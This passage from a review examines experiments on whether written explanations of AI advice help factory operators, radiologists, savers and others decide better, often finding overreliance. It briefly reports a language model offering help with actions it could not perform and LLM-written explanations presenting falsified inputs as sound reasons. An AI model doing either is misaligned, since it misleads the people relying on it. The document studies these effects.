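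In the study by Abbas and colleagues, participants who rated the AI's suggestions as more explainable also tended to have higher situational awareness. It isn't clear which caused which, since someone who understands the plant well will also find advice about it easier to understand. Abbas and colleagues don't list this correlation among those that passed their stricter statistical test.

Every group that received the recommended steps also received the cause and the consequences, so the experiment can't show what the reasons contributed. The faster recoveries may have come entirely from the early warning and the shorter list of steps. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a fifth group whose box said only what to do.

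### When the instructions and the advice seem to disagree

The researchers also took notes on what people did during the sessions. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen instructions to the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to read the full instructions. Several did not notice the suggestion immediately, and others skipped important steps in it.

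Some participants tried to follow both the instructions and the advice. The two often had similar content in different words, which people mistook for a conflict. They then tended to stop using the AI because they found it unhelpful. A similar misunderstanding could easily arise on the detergent line, for instance if the work instructions give a standard speed for a product and the phone shows a higher recommended speed.

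Participants who did not know what result to expect from their actions also often concluded that the actions were not working, gave up the recommended steps and tried something else, sometimes wrongly. The instructions did not say how long to wait after some steps, and people under time pressure were tempted to act again at once. A sentence such as "the pressure should start to rise within two minutes" might have prevented some of these mistakes. No method for scoring features would produce that sentence, because it describes how the tank responds to an action.

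Experienced operators may rely on the advice less than the students did. On average, the participants rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5. When Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six people from the group with AI advice, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written instructions, though six people are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Language-model explanations of a screw-placing robot

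Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, tested explanations that were much closer to ordinary prose. Their example is a robot arm that places screws into holes at various angles. Trained models predict whether the arm will succeed, based on the screw's shape and the arm's properties.

The researchers used a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are connected, to store information about the models, their training data, the robot's tasks and existing explanations of the models. When a user asks a question, GPT-4o first picks the relevant type of entry, such as "dataset", and then a specific entry to start from. It follows the connections from there until it has enough information or finds nothing new, then writes an answer. The graph gives GPT-4o facts about the factory that a table of feature scores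 would not contain.

The ratings came from 20 people with professional experience in AI. Each judged eight answers from a developer's point of view and eight from a worker's, so the "worker" ratings are AI professionals' guesses about what a worker would find helpful. Participants rated helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length from 1 to 5. The researchers had checked beforehand that all the answers were correct, so the ratings concern presentation only.

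Most ratings were in the middle or upper part of the scale. Opinions varied more in the worker role, and unexplained technical terms sometimes caused confusion. Ratings for length fell in that role as the questions became more complex. Participants wanted a short summary before the details, much like the experts who tried the advice system for grinding machines.

Bayer and colleagues also put 24 difficult questions to the system themselves. It often answered vague questions without asking what the user meant, and it sometimes offered help with actions it could not perform. In one test, GPT-4o answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the knowledge graph listed no models for picking them up. But the entry might just as well have been missing because nobody had trained a model for that task yet. On the detergent line, the same reasoning could turn a missing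 record of foam into a statement that the product does not foam.

No factory workers took part in Bayer and colleagues' study, and nobody made a decision about the robot, so it doesn't provide the evidence claimed in the abstract that such explanations work in real manufacturing and support better decisions. It does suggest that a language model can write readable answers about a factory's models when the database behind it is good enough.

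### What each study measured

The studies differ most in whether they recorded what people did, and in whether anyone received the same advice without the explanation:

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Same advice without it? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 48 factory workers | Heatmap | Yes | Decisions, with right and wrong advice counted separately |
| Chest X-rays | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | Yes | Decisions, with right and wrong advice counted separately |
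| Formaldehyde plant | 92 people, mostly students | Cause and consequences in words | No | Speed, accuracy, consequences, workload, awareness |
| Boxberg | 5 power-plant operators | Charts, past cases, alarms | No | Ratings of helpfulness |
| Screw-placing robot | 20 people with AI experience | Answers by a language model | No | Ratings of presentation |

None of these studies measured how a textual explanation alone affects people's behaviour, and no published trial with industrial workers seems to have done so.

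The Siemens task would be a fairly cheap place to start. A third group could see the score with a sentence naming the suspicious component, and a fourth could see a sentence about the features that lowered the score. With thirty wrong scores instead of five, the researchers could also test whether either sentence helps people notice the model's mistakes. The results would apply only to inspection, where a worker can see the defect. Decisions such as line speed, whose results appear only after the operator has acted, would need a separate trial.

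## What do experiments outside industry show about textual explanations?

Outside factories, researchers have tested written explanations on doctors, pension savers, students and people recruited online. Readers usually like the explanations, but the effect on decisions depends a good deal on the task and on whether the advice is right.

### How readers rate the text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven pictures of the kind explanation software produces, including SHAP charts, a LIME chart and a circuit-board heatmap from the Siemens trial. Everyone saw each picture twice, once without text and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model being explained worked and that they trusted its prediction.

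The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and a smaller trial with texts by GPT-4o had similar results. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most, so such texts might help machine operators. But 59 per cent of participants claimed to use these tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for people recruited online, so some may have misread the question.

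Participants in this study did not have to decide anything, including whether the circuit board was defective. The researchers did not compare right predictions with wrong ones, although an extra 0.26 points of trust is undesirable when the prediction is wrong. They also did not test whether participants understood the models better. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect an "illusion" of understanding as easily as a real one.

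At least one of the texts also came close to advertising. The researchers had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements from the original studies, so the text about the circuit board ended with the gain in inspectors' accuracy from the Siemens trial. That gain is a fair reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the tool works. Yet the circuit board had the largest rise in perceived understanding of all seven scenarios, at 0.53 points.

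An older experiment did test what readers had understood. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, showed 39 people an explanation of why a neural network had refused someone credit. Sixteen of them saw a table of LIME scores, and 23 saw a text that a template had produced from the same scores. On average, readers of the text rated their understanding at 4.35 out of 5, against 3.63 for readers of the table. Their answers to factual questions were less impressive:

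| Question | Table of scores | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Which input mattered most? | 81% right | 91% right |
| Which inputs counted in favour of credit? | 90% right | 64% right |
| Which inputs counted against credit? | 93% right | 83% right |
| Was it a close decision? (1 is the right answer, 5 the worst) | 2.00 | 1.30 |

Only the differences on the second and fourth questions are statistically significant, and one favours the text while the other favours the table. The layout probably explains both. The text stated near the top that 81 per cent of the total influence had counted towards refusal, while readers of the table had to work this out. But the table marked every unfavourable input with a minus sign, while the text put the favourable ones in its last sentence as "minor influences".

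The network had wrongly refused credit in this case, but Forrest and colleagues did not ask participants whether someone should challenge the decision. The researchers suggest this question for future studies, and it would have been a better test of whether the text was useful.

### Reasons beside a pension recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. A random half got an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half got a cautious one from GPT-4o. Within each half, about 100 people also got a short paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced return against stability and why some products got little or no money. Participants could earn a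 cash bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

The researchers measured how much of the advice people adopted by comparing the final portfolios of the two halves. The measure would be 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation, since the portfolios would then differ as much as the two recommendations did, and about 0 if everyone had ignored it. It was 0.324 without the paragraph and 0.412 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179).

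The experiment therefore detected no effect of the reasons on adherence, but it did not rule one out. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.22, and 0.22 would be a large increase on 0.324. The experiment also can't show whether reasons lead to better decisions, because the right pension portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants to take. In a factory, by contrast, whether a filler foams over at a given speed does not depend on the operator's preferences.

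The paragraph may have had little effect because it contained little new information. Participants already had a table of every product's past returns and risk, and could see that the recommendation favoured the profitable or the safe ones. The paragraph was also the same for everyone who got a given portfolio, whatever they had first chosen. Yet 27 per cent of participants believed that their own first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3 per cent. People who mistakenly believed this moved less towards the advice, though they stated the belief afterwards, so some may have been making an excuse. General remarks about diversification could not correct the mistake, but a sentence comparing the two portfolios might have.

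### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

When a medical case has a known diagnosis, researchers can count right and wrong decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each, with scans and a short patient description. One group worked without GPT-4. The other three got GPT-4's output in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with about 190 words of step-by-step reasoning.

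| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The radiologists who were given step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who were given little more than the diagnosis. This is one of the better results for written explanations, and it comes from specialists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience.

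Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, however, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it had to write out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. In those cases, the radiologists got 94.0 per cent right with the reasoning, 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis and 95.8 per cent with the list. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. A separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes still favoured the step-by-step format.

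The researchers write in their abstract that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors in the AI's predictions. The last column of the table gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The gain seems to have come mainly from better advice and from radiologists' greater willingness to accept it when it was right. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always in the same ones.

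The ranked list did worst, although doctors are used to weighing several possible diagnoses against each other. This result may not count against Miller's proposal to show people evidence for each option. GPT-4 had ranked the diagnoses, so the list still contained a recommendation, and the short reasons under each diagnosis supported that diagnosis.

### True reasons for wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and visual explanations in a trial with chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not specialists. Each judged 80 images. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw only this suggestion for a quarter of the images, and also saw a heatmap, a written explanation, or both for the rest. The text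 came from a model trained on radiology reports, so it read like a radiologist's note, with details of location, size and certainty.

Participants relied too much on the system when they saw only the text. Adding the heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format. Perhaps participants compared the two and grew suspicious when the text described a shadow in one place and the heatmap highlighted another. A heatmap also helped people at Siemens by giving them a place to check.

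Three experienced radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, whatever the truth of the suggestion itself. These ratings turned out to matter a great deal:

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation full of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | People rightly accept it | People start to doubt it |
| Suggestion wrong | People wrongly accept it | People see through it |

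In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and the explanations misled participants into agreeing with the mistake.

Kayser and colleagues found that true facts do harm when they accompany a wrong recommendation. The same could happen with the detergent factory's sentence. Both of its numbers can be correct on a day when the batch foams, and an operator who checks them may trust the bad advice more as a result. So making sure that every fact in the text is true isn't enough to protect operators.

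### A text that teaches the method

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, from a small test. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how much one member of an online community would trust another, given a diagram of who already trusted whom. Every question appeared twice, once on its own and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. The reasoning raised accuracy by 28.97 per cent and confidence by 24.73 per cent.

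The volunteers knew nothing about this kind of problem beforehand, and the reasoning showed them how to solve it. Suppose Anna trusts Ben a lot and Ben trusts Carla a little. A common rule is that a chain of trust is as strong as its weakest link, so Anna should trust Carla only a little. Someone who has read this rule can apply it to the diagram and find the answer without relying on the model's.

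The test has several weaknesses. People may do better the second time they see a question anyway, and the reasoning may have given away the answer even without its last line. No group saw only the model's answer. The language models got roughly a third of such questions wrong in the researchers' main experiments, and Wang and colleagues don't report separately how volunteers did when the reasoning was faulty.

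Still, the contrast with the pension experiment is suggestive, because the volunteers got a method they had lacked rather than a summary of considerations that, like the savers, they could mostly see already. The radiologists were somewhere in between, since they knew the medicine but could benefit from a chain of reasoning about a hard case. For a machine operator, the equivalent of the volunteers' text would explain how speed, foam and weight affect each other on this product, so that the operator could work out a good speed. A list of the two highest-scoring features is closer to the paragraph the savers got, which mostly summarised what was in their table.

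### Five tasks with language models as readers

None of these experiments gave readers a text made from feature scores and asked them to judge a particular prediction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) did, but its readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, read them and made all 2,730 judgements. The results are therefore evidence about language models, and at most a hint about human readers.

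The explained model used boosted trees to predict how much electricity a household near Paris would use in the coming week. Its nine features were the consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 60 weeks, and each language model turned each week's scores into a text of at most 200 words. In an earlier study by the same team, similar texts received average quality ratings of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5, depending on the writer.

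The readers always had the feature values and the prediction. In the comparisons below they also had the SHAP scores, so the text was the only difference. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Task | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the prediction was | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task, with a placebo as a third version | 45.0 | 47.9 (placebo: 45.8) |
| Predict how the output would change if three inputs changed | 53.3 | 57.9 |
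| Study five past weeks, then estimate the error for a new week | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Judge whether a prediction is reliable, ordinary inputs | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Judge whether a prediction is reliable, falsified inputs | 30.0 | 15.0 |

In the fourth task, readers received texts for only the five past weeks. They then had to work without one, which tested whether they had learned anything that lasted.

The text made no significant difference to accuracy in the first four tasks. However, readers did slightly better with it in three of them, and 60 weeks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. In the fourth task, the text could have done anything from lowering the odds of a right answer by a quarter to more than quadrupling them. The text was also unlikely to help much in the first two tasks, because SHAP scores show what drove a prediction, not how far off it was.

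### Confidence from the wrong text

The placebo in the second task was a real explanation of a different week. It was as fluent as the right one, but an attentive reader could have noticed that the consumption figures and influences it described did not match the data shown.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the readers' average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was significant with the right text and just missed significance with the wrong one (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two texts. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raises confidence, whatever it contains.

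The effect on confidence is small, about a tenth of a point, and it did not show up clearly everywhere. In the first task, confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 when readers got a text in addition to the scores and the model's accuracy figures, but that rise could easily be chance. More interesting than the size of the rise is that a mismatched text raised confidence about as much as the right one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

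The last task gave the clearest result, and the least favorable one for the texts. The researchers falsified the past consumption data, making it too low for the cold months and too high for the warm ones. They then reran the trees and SHAP and had the language models write new texts. These texts faithfully described how the trees had reached their predictions, but the predictions were based on false numbers.

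A good reader should have called these predictions unreliable. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 30 per cent of cases without a text, and in 15 per cent with one. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the only significant effect on accuracy in the study.

The text made readers more inclined to answer "reliable" in every case. On ordinary inputs this looked harmless or even slightly helpful, since they rightly accepted 98.3 per cent of predictions with the text and 95.0 per cent without it. But if half of all inputs were false, the text would lower the share of right answers from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent, a problem that a company would miss if it tested its explanations only on ordinary inputs.

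Suppose the detergent line's weight checker drifts and reports a canister 600 grams over the limit, when no canister in the training data was more than 200 grams over. A forest cannot flag this as unusual, because all its thresholds for weight lie among the values in that data. It treats 600 grams like 200 and may well output "increase". The narrator then writes that the heavy canisters leave ample room for a faster line. An operator who saw only the figure of 600 grams might check the scales, but the narrator's sentence makes the figure sound like a good reason to speed up.

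### Why a fluent text might reassure

Lukassen and colleagues tentatively propose two explanations for these results. One is that readers take fluent writing as a sign of competence. Psychologists have long argued that people who don't examine an argument closely judge it by surface features, such as how well it is written or how expert the author seems. A well-organised text may therefore raise readers' confidence even if they never compare it with the scores.

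In a classic 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people at a photocopier for permission to go first with five pages. Without a reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the person added an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, almost as many as for a real reason (being in a rush). With twenty pages, only the real reason helped. People seem to consider a reason more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them. By analogy, an operator might accept a small change of speed whatever the explanation says, but read the explanation more critically when a mistake would mean an hour of cleaning.

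Studies of AI advice have found similar results. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations led to about as much trust as real ones. According to Lukassen and colleagues, Joe Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that people were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on. These results are people's ratings, so they support the idea that an empty text can please a human reader, but they don't show that it changes decisions.

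The other proposed explanation is that the narrator, a language model told to explain a prediction from its scores, will do so even if the input makes no sense. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 surely contain the information that households near Paris use more electricity in winter, and the researchers had thought that a narrator might point out summer figures in a winter week. Instead, the texts presented the false figures as sensible reasons for the prediction. It isn't clear why, but the prompt may have been too narrow, or the focus on SHAP scores may have led the models to ignore everything else. An instruction to mention implausible values would be easy to add, but nobody in this study tried it.

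Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text than their language models were. This is possible, but an operator has advantages that GPT-4o lacked, such as being able to walk over to the scales.

### Earlier results with charts and highlights

Experiments with people cast doubt on feature scores before language models made it easy to put those scores into prose. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP charts on 159 people, mostly students. Participants had to confirm or dismiss alerts, which were cases that a classifier had flagged. In the first experiment, 102 students saw ten people whom a random forest had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case without the chart and then with it.

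Participants were right 59 per cent of the time without the chart and 61 per cent with it. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit than failing to find a difference. The charts also did not reduce mental effort. A second experiment, in which 57 people handled cases with thirteen features instead of five, found no significant benefit either.

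The charts did change what people thought about. In one case from the second experiment, people mentioned a student's absences from school in 2 of 20 written justifications without the chart and in 11 of 29 with it. So feature scores can draw attention to something people would have overlooked and still not improve their decisions.

Two studies from 2021 are better known. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues had professional fraud analysts review real transactions. The analysts were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations from LIME, SHAP and a similar method recovered only part of the lost accuracy.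 When Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 under more realistic conditions, they found no evidence that the explanations helped.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show similar results. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people given AI advice with an explanation did better than people without any AI, but not better than people given AI advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Including an explanation made no significant difference.

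Most of these experiments were done before language models could write a page of plausible reasoning about a single case. The average results from these experiments may not apply to the step-by-step texts for radiologists, which are a different kind of explanation from a SHAP chart. The averages probably do apply to a sentence that only puts two SHAP scores into words.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

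If people accept advice too readily because they don't think about it, a system could make them think first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and got advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one design they chose before seeing the advice, and in others they had to wait for it or click to request it.

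Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a factory that chose the design users liked best would have picked a less effective one. The designs helped mainly people who enjoy mental effort, so they may do less for people who would otherwise accept advice without thinking.

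On the detergent line, operators could enter their own speed on the phone first and see the recommended speed only if it was far from theirs. Like Miller's lists of evidence, this would suit choosing the starting speed after a change of product better than making small adjustments.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people who rely too much on AI are often making a reasonable trade-off. Checking the advice takes effort, and if the explanation doesn't make checking easier, people may as well accept the answer. The researchers tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI system said which exit a path led to, and the explanation drew the path. The drawing reduced overreliance in hard mazes, because following a line is much quicker than solving a maze. It made little difference in easy ones, because people could find the way themselves.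 A larger reward for right answers also made people less inclined to accept the AI's wrong ones.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people do better than the AI system alone only if it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. This accounts for many of the results above. A drawn path lets people confirm that an exit is right, but even an accurate list of the words or features that influenced a model doesn't show whether the model is right about the case.

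The factory's sentence falls short of this standard, because an operator can check the weight but not the recommendation. A sentence that met the standard would name something that shows whether the advice is right, such as "Foam limits this product's speed, and there is room to go faster while the foam stays below the mark on the filler." The operator could verify the advice at a glance, and would reject it for the right reason when the foam was too high. No experiment has tried such a sentence on a production line, and the maze results come from a much simpler problem, where people can see that a path is wrong.

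### A separate warning for unusual inputs

Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing warnings about inputs unlike the training data separately from the narrative. A simple program would compare each input with the training data, and the screen would show the result before the text. The narrator could then hardly play down the warning. They did not test the idea.

The simplest version of the program would store a range for each feature that covers, say, 98 per cent of the training cases. A canister 600 grams over the limit would fall outside the weight range, so the phone would show "Unusual weight reading: check the scales" and withhold the recommendation. This takes a few lines of code and no language model.

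Such a check would miss some important cases. The falsified electricity figures were odd for the season, but many may have been normal for the year, so a single year-round range would have missed them. Similarly, a reading of 123 grams over the limit may be ordinary for a large canister and absurd for a small one. The factory would need separate ranges for each product and for pairs of readings that normally agree, such as those from two scales. Even then, the check would not flag a foaming batch on a line without a foam sensor.

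## What else decides whether operators follow advice?

An operator can understand a recommendation, find nothing wrong with it and still not change the line speed, for reasons that better wording would not address. For example, the app may be too slow to bother with, or a faster line may mean more work for the crew.

Kernan Freire and colleagues analysed 251 comments they collected over two years from about 40 operators, technicians and managers at two detergent factories. None of the comments they quote is about the speed advice. Most are about the assistant as a whole, and some are about habits and grievances much older than the assistant. But many of the same problems would probably have affected the speed advice.

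### One best practice or many

Upper management wanted all operators to follow a single best practice and reach the highest achievable speed. Some operators thought this was unrealistic because each product and line needs its own settings and, as one of them put it, "everyone has their own approach". The researchers also name ambient temperature and varying raw materials among the things that affect tuning, which supports these operators' view. Other operators were curious about the speeds their colleagues reached and the settings and tricks they used.

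Managers doubted that circumstances explained everything, because even experienced operators reached very different speeds. They thought some operators hid what they knew to protect their position. One operator complained that management had accused him of this after a misunderstanding about what the problem was. Managers also saw operators standing idle, while some operators said running the line left them no time to write reports.

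These comments are about sharing knowledge with colleagues, not the classifier's advice. Still, an operator who believes every line needs its own settings would have little reason to trust a classifier trained on other people's runs.

The two sides agreed much more about faults. When a problem stopped the line, operators were willing to learn from others because everyone wanted it running again. One manager estimated that the factory lost a few hours every week on problems that someone had already solved, and an operator put the loss at half an hour a day for each team and line. The researchers switched from speed tuning to fault solving because of this agreement.

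### When the manager and the operator want different things

Some of the operators who saw little point in sharing tuning knowledge were comfortable with lower, stable speeds. Their incentives may explain this. In the earlier example, the factory should speed up whenever the chance of success is above 75 per cent. But an operator who earns the same wage either way, and has to clean the filler if it foams over, has nothing to gain from speeding up, even when the chance of success is 95 per cent.

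The manager and the operator can agree that the canister is 123 grams over the limit and that the line is running 15 TAKT below its record. The manager concludes that the line should run faster, and the operator concludes that it is running nicely. More accurate feature scores would not help, because the two disagree about what they want from the line. The explanation also depends on the manager's goal, since a gap to the record is a reason to speed up only to someone who wants to get closer to it.

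An explanation can settle a disagreement about facts. If an operator refuses to speed up the line because the product used to foam at higher speeds, a note that it ran 15 TAKT faster last week without foaming might change their mind. But if they object because a faster line makes the shift harder, the manager has to offer something in return, such as a bonus or an extra worker, or accept the slower speed.

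Managers resist advice for similar reasons. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode an AI system's staffing advice. They distrusted the system most when it seemed to leave their own area too short-staffed to stay productive. Many also thought a warehouse changes too quickly for an algorithm to give good advice. Nobody can tell from an override alone whether the manager knew something the system did not or was protecting the area's figures.

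In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) observed that operators under time pressure could resent warnings that disrupted their work, even when the warnings seemed correct. Three experienced press-line operators from the car industry worked through four simulated faults with two displays. One display showed only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, signs of the system's confidence and recommended actions. The fuller display seemed to give the operators steadier trust and a better grasp of the situation. But the study had only three operators, Apak gives no figures for their speed or accuracy, and the recommended actions may have helped more than the causes did.

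### Cameras, doubtful data and slow answers

The detergent assistant also had cameras that tracked where people stood along the line, so that the app could suggest suitable replies. Software reduced each person to an anonymous skeleton of 18 points, and factory employees had no access to the data. The workers' council had approved the system, and posters along the line explained it. Even so, one operator refused to take part in the study because of the tracking, and someone put a sticker over a camera. Factory managers wanted the researchers to get the tracking working again, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off. Another operator wanted management to buy enough cameras to cover the whole line instead of settling for "half-measures".

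Most operators worried about surveillance and unfair evaluation. These worries could extend to the speed advice, even though the cameras had no obvious role in it, because speed is one of the easiest things to evaluate operators on. If an app logged every rejected recommendation, a manager could use the log to question operators about their decisions. Most operators accepted the collection of sensitive data, provided management could not see it.

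Several operators also distrusted the factory's production data. They said the tracking system measured speed inaccurately and sometimes went offline. These faults gave them a reason to ignore its figures and an explanation to offer when a manager asked why a shift had produced so little. Kernan Freire and colleagues caution that operators may resist systems that give managers more accurate information. If the record speed in the phone's explanation came from the same tracking system, citing that speed may have made the advice less convincing to these operators.

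Because of weak Wi-Fi and mobile reception, operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for a response or got none. This affected the whole assistant, but delay is especially a problem for advice based on live data. On a line that fills 40 canisters a minute, information about "the last canister" is 20 canisters out of date after 30 seconds.

Many operators were proud of their expertise, and both operators and managers wanted the assistant to stay in the background. A manager expected it to help operators as long as they "remain the main actor in the work". An operator called it useful as a support but "not a solution". Managers also feared that two or three bad experiences could put operators off, which is not many when the classifier might give advice several times a shift. The researchers recommend reminding operators that they are still responsible for their decisions. This may keep them critical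 of the advice, but it could also encourage them to stick to the speed they know.

### A readable algorithm that people overruled

A few field studies outside manufacturing have recorded how employees responded to advice in their normal work. In one, people rejected advice more often when they could see how the algorithm had produced it.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they got advice from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For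 the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the opaque model's advice and did better with it. DeStefano and colleagues compared models that performed about equally well, so better advice alone does not explain the better results. When allocators overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

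To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were decision-makers. They call one of the causes "overconfident troubleshooting". Suppose a shop sold 2, 4 and 9 handbags in the past three weeks, and the algorithm weights those weeks by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending 6 bags (0.4 + 1.2 + 4.5 = 6.1). An allocator who knows the formula can argue that last week's 9 were a fluke and send 3. The allocator may be overestimating what they know about next week's demand, even though the argument sounds sensible. Allocators could not second-guess the opaque model in this way because they could not see how it calculated its recommendations.

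The factory's explanatory sentence can also give operators a reason to reject the advice. An operator who reads that the last canister was 123 grams over the limit may decide that the scale always reads high after a change of product, and ignore the advice. Sometimes the operator will be right. The sentence makes it easier to reject advice for both good and bad reasons, and we would need a record of which advice was right and wrong to tell which effect is larger.

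However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of understanding an algorithm. The allocators knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers conclude from the interviews that this made its advice more acceptable, an effect they call "social proofing". The two algorithms also used different data, and neither came with a written explanation. At the detergent factory, a respected operator's support might do more to get the speed advice followed than any explanation built from the classifier's features.

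### Advice that allows for what people will do

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing the advice increased compliance. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in which order to put the items in. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases they could not or would not follow a complicated instruction exactly, for example when the items would only just fit.

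The researchers trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages the model had picked out, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and the average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The drop in switching slightly overstates the improvement, because a packer already told to use a roomier box has less reason to switch. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the new instructions were an improvement.

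An adviser for the filling line could do something similar. If operators usually reject a jump of 15 TAKT but accept 5, it could recommend 5 and check the result before recommending more. But when operators reject advice because they see foam, the factory should collect data on foam instead of training the software to predict their refusals.

A little freedom to adjust advice can also make people more willing to use it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants predicted students' results on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew to be imperfect. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, but 76 per cent did when they could change each prediction by up to ten points. In a second study, lowering the limit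 from ten points to two hardly changed how many people chose the model. People who could adjust the model's predictions also predicted more accurately, because they stayed closer to the model than they would have on their own.

The detergent operators already had more freedom than this, since the phone recommended only a direction and they could ignore it. The result would matter more if the factory introduced automatic speed control, because operators who can correct the automatic setting by 2 TAKT may be less inclined to switch it off.

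### Advice only some of the time

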